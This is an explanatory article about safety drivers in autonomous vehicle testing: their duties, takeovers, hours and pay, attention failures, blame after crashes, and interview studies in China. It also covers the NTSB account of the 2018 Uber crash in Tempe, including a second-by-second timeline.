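# Working conditions and grievances of safety drivers in autonomous vehicle testing

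## What a safety driver does and who employs them

Companies that test self-driving vehicles employ safety drivers to sit in the vehicle, monitor its driving and take control when needed. The tests evaluate the automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. Developers run these tests on public roads because simulators and closed tracks leave out much of what happens in real traffic, and most places that allow such tests require a human supervisor for the vehicle. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, already carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, but it still often uses safety drivers for testing.

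Waymo calls its safety drivers autonomous specialists, Zoox calls them vehicle operators, and Tesla advertises for AI safety operators. California's legal term is "autonomous vehicle test driver". The state's 2026 rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, define this as a licensed person in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises both the vehicle and the automated driving system, and can take over immediately at any time.

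Under that definition, the job demands a lot of one person's attention. How well someone does it depends partly on the individual and partly on the working conditions: the hours, the number of people in the car, the instructions, and what happens to the faults they report. How much these conditions affect the quality of supervision is a recurring question in the industry's best-documented cases.

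### A shift from start to finish

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a detailed voluntary code for how a shift should run, *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). Companies adapt the code, and its content went into *J3018* (2020), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International.

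Before the safety driver gets in, a support team confirms that new software has passed its tests, collects the logs of earlier drives, looks for problems such as construction on the route, and checks that the crew is rested and sober. At the start of the shift, the crew walks around the vehicle with a checklist covering tires, windshield, lights, batteries and sensors, which must be clean and firmly mounted. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* (2026), an advertisement for the job in Austin, Texas, also lists sensor calibration and software status among the checks before a shift.

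A manager then briefs the crew on the route, the weather, the procedure after a crash, changes to the software since the crew last drove, and weaknesses that engineers already know about. The briefing also covers the test plan, including what the drive should find out, which determines when the safety driver should step in or hold back. Test objectives vary. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, lists mapping, durability testing, new hardware and new software among Waymo's missions, and some missions include stretches of manual driving.

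On the route, the safety driver switches on the automated driving system and monitors it. The work varies with the system's level of automation, which SAE grades from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China who had worked with Level 3 or Level 4 vehicles. The Level 3 systems handed control back to the driver in situations they could not handle. The Level 4 systems went into a safe state, for instance by pulling over, and did not actively hand over control. In both, the driver had to judge constantly whether the vehicle could cope with the situation ahead, and to act before the danger arrived.

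The consortium's cabin rules leave the driver little to do except watch. The driver may not use a phone, eat, smoke or wear headphones, and should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle. The code also calls for a driver monitoring system, typically a camera and software that detect when the driver looks away or gets drowsy. As a baseline, it recommends a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed usually drove for no more than an hour at a time.

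When the vehicle does something wrong, the safety driver brakes, steers or accelerates. For 23 of the 26 drivers in China, this shut off the automation, and they immediately had to do all of the driving. The vehicle records the event, but someone still has to explain what the driver saw, what the vehicle seemed about to do, and why waiting looked unsafe. This is one reason typing speed appears among the hiring criteria.

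After the trip, the crew meets with engineers and test staff to discuss whether the drive met its objective, log faults, and document every unplanned intervention. They add any remaining limitations to the briefing list for later shifts. If nobody acts on the log, the next crew encounters the same fault, perhaps without warning.

### Takeover and disengagement

A takeover occurs when the safety driver takes control from the automated driving system by braking, steering or accelerating. A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual control, whether the human or the system starts it. If a driver brakes for a child the software has missed, that is both a takeover and a disengagement. Disengagements also occur when the system drops out because a sensor has failed, or when the crew turns it off at the end of a planned test, but these are much less relevant to counts of near misses.

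California's earlier rules tied the term "disengagement" to a failure of the technology or a need for the driver to take over for safety, but people in the industry used it for any switch-off, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium stopped using the word. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old reporting duty as covering even routine and precautionary interventions. The department dropped that duty because the figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report only cases in which a test driver takes over after a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They no longer have to report purely precautionary takeovers, which may remove one reason to discourage caution.

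For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. They found that the companies still use takeovers to evaluate a system, alongside collisions, fault rates and comfort. Engineers also study the record of each takeover to find the defect that caused it.

When a safety driver brakes, the action both protects people and produces a measurement, and these two purposes can conflict. Suppose a car is closing on a cyclist and has not yet slowed. If the driver brakes at once, the cyclist is safe, but the engineers do not learn whether the car would have braked a second later. Waiting that second would let them find out, but it would put the cyclist at risk. Companies handle this differently. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the company wanted staff to be less sensitive about takeovers so that it could see how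 the vehicle reacted. Another driver's manager insisted on taking over at the first sign of trouble and never testing the car's limits.

A partial solution is to let the driver intervene early and then reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Staff at Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, did this in 2018 by analyzing the footage after a disengagement, according to TechRadar's *How GM Cruise trains the humans who operate its self-driving cars*. The answer depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, however, and the practitioners who spoke to Song and colleagues named the fidelity of simulation as one of the limits on their confidence in test results.

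### Who else is in the car

Some safety drivers work alone. Others share the car with a second operator or with one or more engineers.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends having at least two people on board during early testing. The safety driver concentrates on the road, while the co-driver takes notes, monitors the system's status, talks to the control center and points out hazards. Either of them should feel free to raise a concern. Cruise divided the work similarly in 2018. The tester at the wheel gave feedback only by voice, to keep their eyes on the road, and the second tester monitored and reported the data. TechRadar described two-person crews as the norm among self-driving companies at the time, except at Uber, which had removed its second operator.

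An engineer rides along to change the software and try it on the road. Drivers in China said that busy engineers taught them some commands so that they could help with tuning and look things up in the database. The drivers valued this because it was often their only technical education. But while the engineer is reading code, the driver may be the only one of the two watching the road.

Safety drivers commonly work alone, with nobody else to take notes or call out hazards. Chu and colleagues found that this was one of the two standard forms of road test in China, and American employers also currently recruit for it.

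### Employers, hours and pay

Tesla and Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, recruit their safety drivers directly. Waymo's safety drivers work for what the company calls a transportation partner, which BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* identifies as Transdev, a contractor that also runs bus services. Transdev's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator* (2025), a job advertisement for West Los Angeles, describes the work as operating and evaluating vehicles for Waymo, alone or with a co-driver. Staffing agencies also supply drivers. The application form for Trucking People's *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver*, a job in Miami on a rolling contract, includes a question about Zoox, the robotaxi company.

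When a developer uses a contractor, the contractor hires and pays the safety drivers who supervise the developer's software. A driver's complaint about harsh braking may then have to pass through the contractor's management before it reaches an engineer who could act on it.

Pay varies by city and employer. Transdev's *Autonomous Vehicle Tester* (2026), a post in San Antonio, Texas, pays $21 an hour, or about $44,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks. A year earlier, the West Los Angeles job started at $28 an hour, and the agency's Miami job pays $25. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* post in San Francisco pays $25.25 to $34. Tesla's five-grade scale for test operators runs from $22.73 to $43.20 in its *AI Safety Operator* listing for Aurora, Colorado, plus cash and stock awards. Zoox's *Shift Lead, Robotaxi Vehicle Operations* (2026), a job leading a team of vehicle operators, pays $36 to $50.

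Both Transdev jobs involve six to eight hours a day in charge of a vehicle, five days a week. Tesla's Austin operators also drive for six to eight hours, in shifts of eight and a half hours or, on a Friday-to-Monday pattern, ten and a half. One night shift runs from midnight to 8:30 a.m., and overtime is typical. Waabi's base shift in Lancaster, Texas, lasts ten hours and may start earlier or end later when loads need to move. Tesla adds 10% to the base rate for afternoon and night shifts, and the Miami job pays up to 7% extra for nights and weekends, so the higher rates cover some of the hours when people find it hardest to stay alert.

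The entry requirements are modest. Transdev does not require experience as a safety driver, but applicants must be at least 21, have a high school diploma and three years of driving on public roads, and type 40 words a minute. They must also pass a background check, a drug screen and a review of their driving record. Applicants in Miami must type 45 words a minute and pass a driving test with cones, parking and city streets. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends also screening for temperament, so that candidates are interested in new technology but do not trust it naively, and expect it to fail.

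In China, companies looked for people who already drove for a living. The 26 safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years, including their time as safety drivers. Many had worked for ride-hailing or delivery platforms. New recruits trained for several weeks or months, first in the classroom and on a closed course, then on city streets beside a coach. One driver recalled three strict exams that about half the group failed. The training focused on how to operate the vehicle and covered much less about how its software worked.

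### How attention fails

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Someone waiting at a window for a delivery van watches closely for the first ten minutes, but after an hour the van can arrive without their noticing while they are still at the window. The effect depends on how long the person has been watching and how rarely anything happens, so it can affect safety drivers on their first day, even if they are diligent and don't trust the machine.

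Automation complacency, which develops over a longer period, is the tendency to check an automated system less after seeing it work well for a long time. A complacent safety driver may be wide awake, but after hundreds of passes through an intersection without a problem, looking twice seems pointless. According to the consortium's code, better software makes the safety driver's job harder, because failures become rarer and the driver has to stay vigilant for longer between them.

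Passive fatigue is tiredness caused by monotonous monitoring with little to do. It differs from tiredness caused by hard effort or poor sleep, and people who have slept well can still develop it. Favaro and colleagues similarly distinguish task-related fatigue from internal fatigue, which comes mostly from lack of sleep, and note that the two can occur together and add up. Safety drivers working on quiet roads at four in the morning are exposed to both.

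### The grievances

Safety drivers object to long hours, which extend the time they spend monitoring the car and cut into their sleep. They describe unclear test objectives, which leave them unsure whether an early takeover will count as good judgment or as spoiled data. Some repeatedly report the same fault and hear nothing back; one driver in China told Chu and colleagues that a car kept making the same mistake at the same intersection long after several reports. Others have suffered injuries, including the whiplash and sprains that BGR links to hard braking and sudden maneuvers at Waymo and Zoox. Drivers also complain of being blamed for the system's errors. One of the drivers in China said that drivers may share responsibility for causing a crash if they take over just before it, but have failed at the job if they do not.

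## What safety drivers say: interviews with 26 drivers in China

The fullest account of these grievances in drivers' own words comes from Chu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They interviewed 26 drivers between March and July 2022, recruiting them through professional groups, social media and personal contacts. They sought out women and people from different companies, but 24 of the 26 were men. The drivers came from eight companies, and 11 had worked for more than one. Their experience ranged from six months to five and a half years. Nine had already left their jobs, which probably made it easier for them to complain.

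Two of the researchers first watched safety drivers at work to help plan the questions. Pairs of researchers then interviewed each driver online for about an hour, using a set list of topics but following up on what the driver said. They transcribed the 29 hours of recordings, labeled the passages and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

Interviews like these can show what problems exist and how drivers reason about them, but they're much weaker evidence of how common the problems are. If eight drivers mention punishment after accidents, the other 18 may have escaped it or just not brought it up. The researchers also didn't measure how well anyone supervised a car, so any link between working conditions and supervision is based on what the drivers said.

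### Instructions to wait and instructions to act

When little was at stake, the drivers mostly followed their employer's policy on whether to take over early or late. In an emergency, they said, they stopped thinking about policy and took the wheel. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the automated driving system might be making the right decision, and one said that being proved wrong many times would not change that preference.

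The same instinct appeared in a much safer setting. *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations* (Fox and Martelaro, 2025) describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University watched bus operators in Canada test a collision-warning system at a closed site, with dummies for pedestrians and a speed limit of 20 km/h. Some operators' instinct was to brake early, which conflicted with instructions meant to test their reaction time.

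This limits the harm that an instruction to wait can do, but the instruction still affects what drivers do before a situation looks like an emergency. A driver who has learned to let odd behavior continue has less time to intervene if it becomes dangerous. One of the drivers in China pointed out that some situations develop too fast for anyone to change the outcome. Drivers also experiment on their own. Another admitted to occasionally letting the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, while knowing that this was wrong and that the system might record it. Instructions to wait may not be confined to China, since Tesla has been accused of telling operators to delay takeovers.

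Companies might give drivers clearer instructions if they knew how much evidence they needed. The nine engineers, testers, researchers and managers interviewed by Song and colleagues had no common standard for this. A system analyst in Sweden found it hard to say how much road data would prove a system mature, and harder still to define "safe enough." Others used mileage targets, or relied partly on experience where the boundary was unclear. If nobody can say when the evidence is sufficient, companies can always argue for letting the car run a little longer. This is an inference, because Song and colleagues did not ask how the uncertainty affects drivers' instructions.

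### New software and old faults

A driver supervising a car has to predict what it will do next. One driver told Chu and colleagues that it took about a year to get to know the car. Every change to the software or hardware makes some of that knowledge out of date, and engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what a new version was like. One driver said even the engineers did not know when it might malfunction. Another remembered an update with many strange problems that the engineers could not explain. In another case, a remote engineer said the car was fixed and asked the driver to test it, but had not set it up correctly, and the driver nearly hit an obstacle.

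Training did little to fill the gap. One company had warned its drivers that radar often misses low objects, but a driver who suddenly met an obstacle in the road found the warning hard to use and learned more from being startled. Many drivers preferred to learn by trial and error, so they discovered a new version's weaknesses in live traffic. Companies examined recruits closely but, after the novice period, paid less attention to whether drivers still understood the car correctly. A driver could keep working with an outdated understanding of the car, and nobody would notice until something went wrong.

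Of the working conditions in the study, this is probably the one that most directly worsens supervision. Drivers who know only that there is a new version have to watch for everything, whereas knowing that it brakes late for cyclists, for example, would let them watch for cyclists. The pre-shift briefing in the American industry's voluntary code would have dealt with much of this complaint.

What happened after a fault report could raise or lower a driver's morale. One driver felt satisfaction when a reported problem disappeared after a few days. The driver whose car kept failing at the same intersection came to feel that the company didn't want to pay attention. Drivers also left some doubts unreported. One was afraid of looking incompetent by asking the boss about simple problems, and instead asked colleagues, who did not always know the answer. Another, not being an engineer, kept theories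 about faults private until certain of them. When drivers keep vague suspicions to themselves, a test program may lose its earliest warning of a fault.

Engineers sometimes leave faults unfixed for reasons other than neglect. A system tester at a Chinese vehicle manufacturer told Song and colleagues that some critical failures happen only occasionally and that the team struggles to reproduce them under identical conditions. Tracing one can require testers, the people responsible for each system, and outside suppliers to work together. A product engineer at another Chinese manufacturer had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles, especially when someone had to transfer the data by hand or the vehicle was in another region. Both described shortages of time and equipment, which can force teams to accept known limitations. A senior engineer in Britain said that a model may behave differently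 after being converted and compressed to run on a vehicle's computer, so a version that did well in development can still surprise the safety driver.

Seven of these nine practitioners were existing contacts of the research team, and they were describing their own organizations' work. Their accounts are still plausible, but they fit some of the drivers' complaints better than others. For example, a fault that recurs every time the car approaches one intersection is presumably easy to reproduce, so it seems more likely that the company had other priorities or had decided not to fix it. Drivers cannot tell which explanation is right unless someone replies to their report, which takes much less work than a repair.

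Companies tended to program their cars to drive very cautiously. The cars moved slowly and stopped readily, which made other vehicles more likely to run into the back of them. Safety drivers therefore had to watch the road behind as well as the road ahead, which novices did not always manage. Some road users added to the risk by stopping in front of test cars on purpose to see how they would react. One driver believed that people who had been held up by one of the company's cars took revenge on the next one they met. Another said that taxi drivers had often bullied test cars a few years earlier, when there were many news reports that self-driving cars would replace human drivers.

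### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

When Chu and colleagues interviewed the drivers, Chinese traffic law did not recognize a self-driving car as a responsible party, so the safety driver was held responsible instead. If the software broke a traffic rule, the driver lost points on their own license. One driver said that the company paid some compensation but could not restore the points. Losing points is serious for people who drive for a living, because a bad record can shut them out of other driving jobs.

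Employers also imposed their own penalties. They judged safety drivers on mileage, working hours and, above all, accidents. Eight of the 26 said that their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. One company with a zero-tolerance policy reasoned that it hired safety drivers to ensure safety, so any accident was their responsibility. Another held experienced drivers responsible for accidents caused by the newcomers they had trained. Companies generally did not hold drivers responsible for collisions that other people caused, but two-thirds of the drivers still considered their company's rules unfair.

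Some employers were more lenient and reduced the driver's responsibility if the automation was on at the time, unless the driver had been asleep, distracted, drinking water or using a phone. Under some of these policies, the company took full responsibility for a collision if the driver had not intervened.

Two of the drivers described how a safety driver can be blamed for a crash whether or not they intervene. One said that instinct makes a person grab the wheel just before an accident, and that it can then be hard to establish whether they helped to cause it. The other expected to carry some responsibility either way, even though the company said it would analyze the data. Suppose, for example, that a car in automated mode does not slow down for a stopped truck, and the driver realizes this when a collision is already likely. If the driver does nothing, the log will show that the software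 drove into the truck, and the company may accept responsibility or may say that the driver failed to do the one thing the job requires. If the driver brakes and swerves but still hits the truck, the log will show a human in control at the moment of impact, and somebody will have to work out whether the maneuver made the crash worse.

Only a successful takeover keeps the driver out of trouble, and even that may be unwelcome to an employer who wanted to see what the car would do. A driver who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore take over very early or not at all. Early takeovers are also safer for everyone else on the road. But a company that asks drivers to hold back pushes takeovers toward the moment when they are least likely to succeed. If it also blames drivers for crashes that follow a takeover, they bear the consequences of those failures. Either policy alone would do less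 damage. Chu and colleagues don't report how many of the drivers worked under both.

Drivers who discussed the dilemma said they would take over even if doing so could not prevent the crash. One said fear of liability would never make them let an accident happen, but added that they couldn't speak for their colleagues. Another gave the more practical reason that the company might blame them even if they did nothing. These answers are hard to take entirely at face value, since few people whose job is preventing crashes would tell a researcher that they might let one happen to protect themselves. But they match what the wider group said about acting on instinct in emergencies.

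Chu and colleagues accept that strict rules can strengthen a driver's sense of responsibility, while weakening the driver's rights. The larger harm to safety may come after an incident, when engineers need to know what the driver saw and did. A driver who expects punishment has a reason to leave out a moment of inattention, though the interviews don't show that this happened.

A draft revision of China's road traffic law in August 2026 would make companies liable for violations by automated driving, according to *一台没有方向盘的车，撞上了一群靠方向盘吃饭的人* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. If the revision passes and covers test cars with a safety driver on board, drivers should no longer get license points for the automated system's violations, one of the clearest injustices in the interviews. The revision would not by itself stop employers from disciplining drivers after a crash.

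### Attention and long hours

Twenty-four of the 26 drivers told Chu and colleagues that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said that their attention fell, even over long periods, and some said that it rose. One became more tense the longer the drive went on. Laboratory studies of automated driving, by contrast, have often found that attention falls.

Chu and colleagues offer several explanations. The drivers took regular breaks and usually worked stints of an hour or less. They drove on city streets, where something unexpected was always happening, and unlike in a simulator, a mistake could injure them or get them fired. Their companies also expected them to assess the traffic themselves alongside the software. They were also trained professionals who had passed tests of responsiveness.

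The researchers add that drivers may have been reluctant to admit to neglecting their duty. This is a serious concern, because even the more lenient companies' rules did not protect drivers who had been inattentive. Even an honest driver may never learn of a hazard they missed if nothing came of it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of drivers' effort than of their performance. That effort was tiring, and one driver described the work as very hard on the brain and the end of the day as exhausting.

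A later survey of 32 robotaxi test operators in Wuhan is less reassuring. He, Xia and Dai distributed the questionnaire in September 2023 and reported the results in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025). Fourteen operators (43.8%) felt bored and tired after an hour of driving. Only two reported fatigue in the morning. The most common reason for taking over was heavy traffic and congestion, which 19 operators named.

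Both results can be true. The drivers in the earlier interviews usually stopped at about the point where the Wuhan operators reported getting tired, and a tired person can still watch the road. But the Wuhan operators' boredom is hard to reconcile with the idea that city streets keep people alert, since they were also testing robotaxis in a city. Drivers may also find it easier to admit boredom in a survey than to two researchers on a call. The exact percentage means little with 32 respondents from one city, but the survey does give a reason to doubt that almost nobody in this job loses focus.

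These interviews do not show whether long hours make supervision worse. Chu and colleagues report how long drivers usually spent at the wheel without a break, but not the length of shifts, days worked per week, overtime or sleep, and they did not compare people on long shifts with people on short ones. Someone who drives for 50 minutes at a time can still have a ten-hour day, and one driver talked about being stuck in the car all day. At most, the study supports the claim that drivers who work short stints on busy streets generally believe they stay alert. This is weak evidence for short stints, and we can infer almost nothing from it about an American operator in charge of a vehicle for six to eight hours a day.

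### Seats, screens and restrooms

The interviews in China contain little about physical comfort, but several studies of other vehicle operators describe it in detail. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 13-week trial of a self-driving shuttle early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The shuttle carried older and disabled people between two residential communities and a medical center, at no more than 18 km/h. Four operators took part. The service ran five days a week from 8:30 a.m. until after 5:30 p.m., and the operator had an hour and a half of breaks.

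The operators sat on a backup seat with no backrest, which forced them into a position the seatbelt did not suit. A screen showing the satellite connection and sensor data was above their heads, so they had trouble checking it while watching the road. Checking it mattered because the shuttle depended on the satellite signal to locate itself and could brake hard without warning when it lost the signal. It could also brake when its sensors mistook steam from manholes for an obstacle. After one route-planning failure, the shuttle swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat.

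Poor working conditions and poor supervision in this vehicle were partly the same problem, because operators could not comfortably see the information that might have warned them of trouble. With experience, they partly made up for this by learning to recognize the patterns behind the failures and taking control in advance. It is unknown whether discomfort ever caused an operator to miss a hazard, because Zhong and colleagues did not measure this and the manufacturer refused to release its operating data.

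Fox and Martelaro found similarly bad seats at a shuttle company operating in several American cities. The seats lacked proper lumbar support or cushioning, and attendants had to twist around frequently to see what was happening. They also had to raise their arms to use the display, which strained their bodies and made their inputs less accurate. At one site with complicated traffic and frequent manual interventions, attendants called the work mentally and physically fatiguing. The cabins are probably uncomfortable for attendants because manufacturers design them for passengers and expect the attendant to be temporary.

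Other complaints concern the hours between incidents. TaskUs' *Empowering the People Powering Autonomous Vehicles* draws on interviews with field operators, who take manual control of vehicles when necessary, provide roadside support and help passengers. TaskUs lists long hours sitting in one place, extreme weather, and limited access to parking and restrooms. Long waits make it hard to stay alert, and a sudden emergency then causes a spike of stress. Operators often have to resolve incidents and make high-stakes decisions without immediate backup. But many enjoy working outdoors, and former professional drivers and security staff value the chance to learn technical skills.

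TaskUs, which produced this study, is an outsourcing company that sells the services of safety drivers, so it has a commercial interest in how the job looks and in the remedies that clients might pay for. Its summary does not give the number of interviewees. The list of stressors omits pay, discipline and responsibility for crashes, the subjects on which a supplier and its workers are most likely to disagree. Still, TaskUs has little reason to invent a shortage of restrooms, and the complaint about long waits is consistent with the boredom that the operators in Wuhan reported.

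### Pay, prospects and the disappearing seat

For many of the drivers in China, the job was better than their previous work. Sixteen of the 26 had driven for gig platforms and eight had driven taxis. One told Chu and colleagues that the pay wasn't very good but covered the bills, and that comprehensive insurance and a housing fund made the job much better than driving for DiDi, the ride-hailing company. The researchers give no wage figures. Having had worse jobs helps explain why drivers put up with rules they thought unfair, and why the threat of dismissal is effective.

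The drivers saw little future in the work. One felt "extinguished" after a long time in the job and said nobody learns anything by staring at a car every day. Another thought anyone who could drive could replace them. Several believed companies preferred younger people, and 24 of the 26 were under 40. However, Sixth Tone's *On the Go* describes a 43-year-old woman who had recently joined Baidu's robotaxi division in Wuhan as a safety operator.

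The drivers could also lose their jobs if the technology succeeds. One driver hoped it would improve enough to make the job easier, but not enough to make it unnecessary. This is an awkward position for someone whose task is to find faults so that engineers can fix them, though there's no sign in the interviews that anyone kept quiet about a fault for this reason.

The risk is greatest in robotaxis. In November 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued its *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, which called for trained safety staff aboard automated passenger and freight vehicles but let companies monitor driverless taxis remotely. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* profiles a former driving instructor who became a safety operator at Pony.ai, a Chinese self-driving company, in 2021, when a car might need five or six takeovers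 a day. He thought fully driverless operation was at least seven or eight years away, but by the end of 2022 Pony.ai had approval to test without anyone in the car. He moved to remote assistance, where he is now a team leader.

His career shows that a safety driver can move into an office job, but not how many can. The workers in the article all had jobs in remote assistance, and several had been promoted. The article doesn't include drivers the company had let go, if there were any. Pony.ai also requires a safe driving record for remote assistance, so a safety driver who lost license points because of the software's mistakes could find it harder to get the job that replaces the old one.

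The number of these jobs per car will probably fall. KrASIA cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that one remote worker now supports six vehicles and could support 26 by 2035. Larger fleets would offset some of that decline. But Huxiu's *无人驾驶网约车终于能自己赚钱了，可困在方向盘后的几百万失业中年人怎么办？* (2026), a commentary mainly about ride-hailing drivers, argues that remote jobs come nowhere near replacing lost driving jobs one for one.

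Safety drivers who cannot move to an office job may have to go back to ride-hailing, where the market is already crowded. Ride-hailing drivers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou averaged about 13 orders a day, according to figures Huxiu published in September 2026, but needed 18 to 20 to break even. Safety drivers therefore have a lot to lose by admitting a mistake.

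## Uber in Tempe: long shifts and one operator instead of two

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Camera footage showed that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, whereas the interviews in China relied on drivers' own accounts of their attention.

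The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A supporting document, the *Operations Factors Factual Report*, describes the shifts, breaks, training and staffing at the Tempe site. Together they give enough detail to work out which of Uber's working conditions probably contributed to the crash and which probably didn't.

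### Ten teams and 40 cars

In Tempe, Uber had 40 modified Volvo SUVs and 254 safety drivers, whom it called vehicle operators. They worked under a site manager and 16 supervisors, about one for every 16 operators. Eight of the ten teams of operators worked five 8.5-hour shifts a week, and the other two worked four 10.5-hour shifts, from Friday to Monday. Tesla now advertises the same shift lengths in Austin. Three of the Tempe teams finished at 2:30 or 3:30 a.m. Vasquez was on one of these at her own request, working from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday.

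The cars mostly drove an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. The fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, and Vasquez had supervised a car on it in automated mode 73 times.

Uber's rules allowed up to ten hours of driving after eight consecutive hours off duty. Operators could drive for at most four and a half hours before they had to take a break of 20 to 40 minutes, and Uber recommended a break of up to 20 minutes every two and a half hours. Vasquez got one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks per shift. Uber had no fatigue policy. In February 2018, it emailed supervisors a reminder that tired operators should not drive and could go home without being disciplined.

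Shortly after the crash, CityLab (2018), a news site about cities, interviewed two former operators, Ryan Kelley, who had worked in Pittsburgh, and an anonymous man who had worked in Tempe. They described shifts of eight to ten hours with one scheduled 30-minute lunch break, often alone and on the same loops. Kelley said that sitting for so long and the cars' frequent hard braking wore down his health, and that hours into a night shift he could feel his attention waning. He had no mileage target, but he felt that some managers wanted him to skip breaks and cover more distance. Uber replied that operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes as often as they needed, without consequences.

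Uber had dismissed both men earlier that year. It accused Kelley of rolling through a stop sign, which he disputed, and the other man of using his phone while the car was moving. Both had a motive to blame the job, but their account of the breaks is compatible with Uber's written rules. A half-hour lunch in the middle of an eight-and-a-half-hour shift leaves two four-hour stretches, which is within the mandatory limit. Their disagreement with Uber was over whether operators could take the shorter rests without annoying a manager.

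In Tempe, operators may also have spent much less time at the wheel than on shift. In the nearly eight months after she finished training, Vasquez logged 234 hours of driving, 152 of them in automated mode. At her 40 hours a week, that is about six weeks' work. Part of the gap probably dates from her first three months, when she could also ride as the second operator. Another reason may be that operators outnumbered cars. At 10 p.m. on a Sunday, three of the ten teams were on duty, or about 75 people for 40 cars if the teams were equally large. Operators may therefore have spent eight to ten hours behind the wheel on the busiest days but less on a typical night.

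The former operators' complaint about boredom is more convincing. They describe automation complacency that they experienced themselves. Internal figures cited by CityLab show that cars on one Tempe loop averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions in March 2017. The anonymous operator, who left in early 2018, said an hour or two could pass without a takeover, which made it tempting to look away because the car would react anyway. In CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018), a third former operator, Ian Bennett, said it was hard to stay completely vigilant after months in which nothing went badly wrong.

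### From two operators to one

Until the fall of 2017, two operators rode in each car. The one in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. Vasquez began working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

Uber told the NTSB that switching from two operators to one allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new dashboard tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. It told CityLab that staff could add the notes from the car's logs after the car returned to base. A spokeswoman said that maintaining safety had never been the second operator's role.

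That is hard to reconcile with the duties listed in the NTSB's account of the operation. The second operator was supposed to identify abnormal driving, call out road signs (which requires watching the road), help with navigation and talk to the operations center. Kelley said that second operators also watched the sidewalks for people who might step into traffic, and that having company helped the driver stay alert.

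After the change, the person at the wheel also had to take the notes. With one or two taps on the tablet, operators could record an event outside such as a stopped school bus, odd behavior by the software, or a problem with the equipment. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and operators were supposed to press one, if possible, to show whether the situation had been hazardous. According to CityLab's follow-up article, solo operators were not supposed to touch the screen without stopping first, but the NTSB, which examined the system itself, found that it accepted these short notes while the car was moving. Kelley told CityLab he liked to look at the screen to check whether the car had seen what he had.

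The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but concluded that merging the two roles still increased the demands on the remaining operator. The change also removed a safeguard, because a second person might have spotted a hazard in time and reminded the driver of their responsibilities.

The second effect matters more for the crash. Vasquez did not touch the tablet during her last 19 minutes of driving, so note-taking did not distract her. But a colleague in the passenger seat would have seen her looking at a phone and could have reported it. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, and managers usually checked the cabin video only after such a report.

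### The last six seconds

The table converts the NTSB's timeline to distances at 45 mph, or 66 feet per second. The real distances were slightly shorter because the car was already slowing for a planned right turn, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Distance at 45 mph | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 396 ft (121 m) | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
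| 5.6 | 370 ft (113 m) | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 257 ft (78 m) | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 172 ft (52 m) | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 99 ft (30 m) | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 79 ft (24 m) | Recognizes an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
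| 1 | 66 ft (20 m) | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 13 ft (4 m) | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 1.3 ft (0.4 m) | Automated driving switches off | Starts steering left |

The automated driving system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard and left it to its operators, whom it trained to look out for jaywalkers. The operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

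Uber used the one-second delay because it did not want its cars to brake hard for no reason, and the software often raised false alarms. If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, it would brake, but not at full force. If it could not avoid one within Uber's braking limits, it would only slow gradually and alert the operator. Uber relied on the operator to recognize the emergency and take over.

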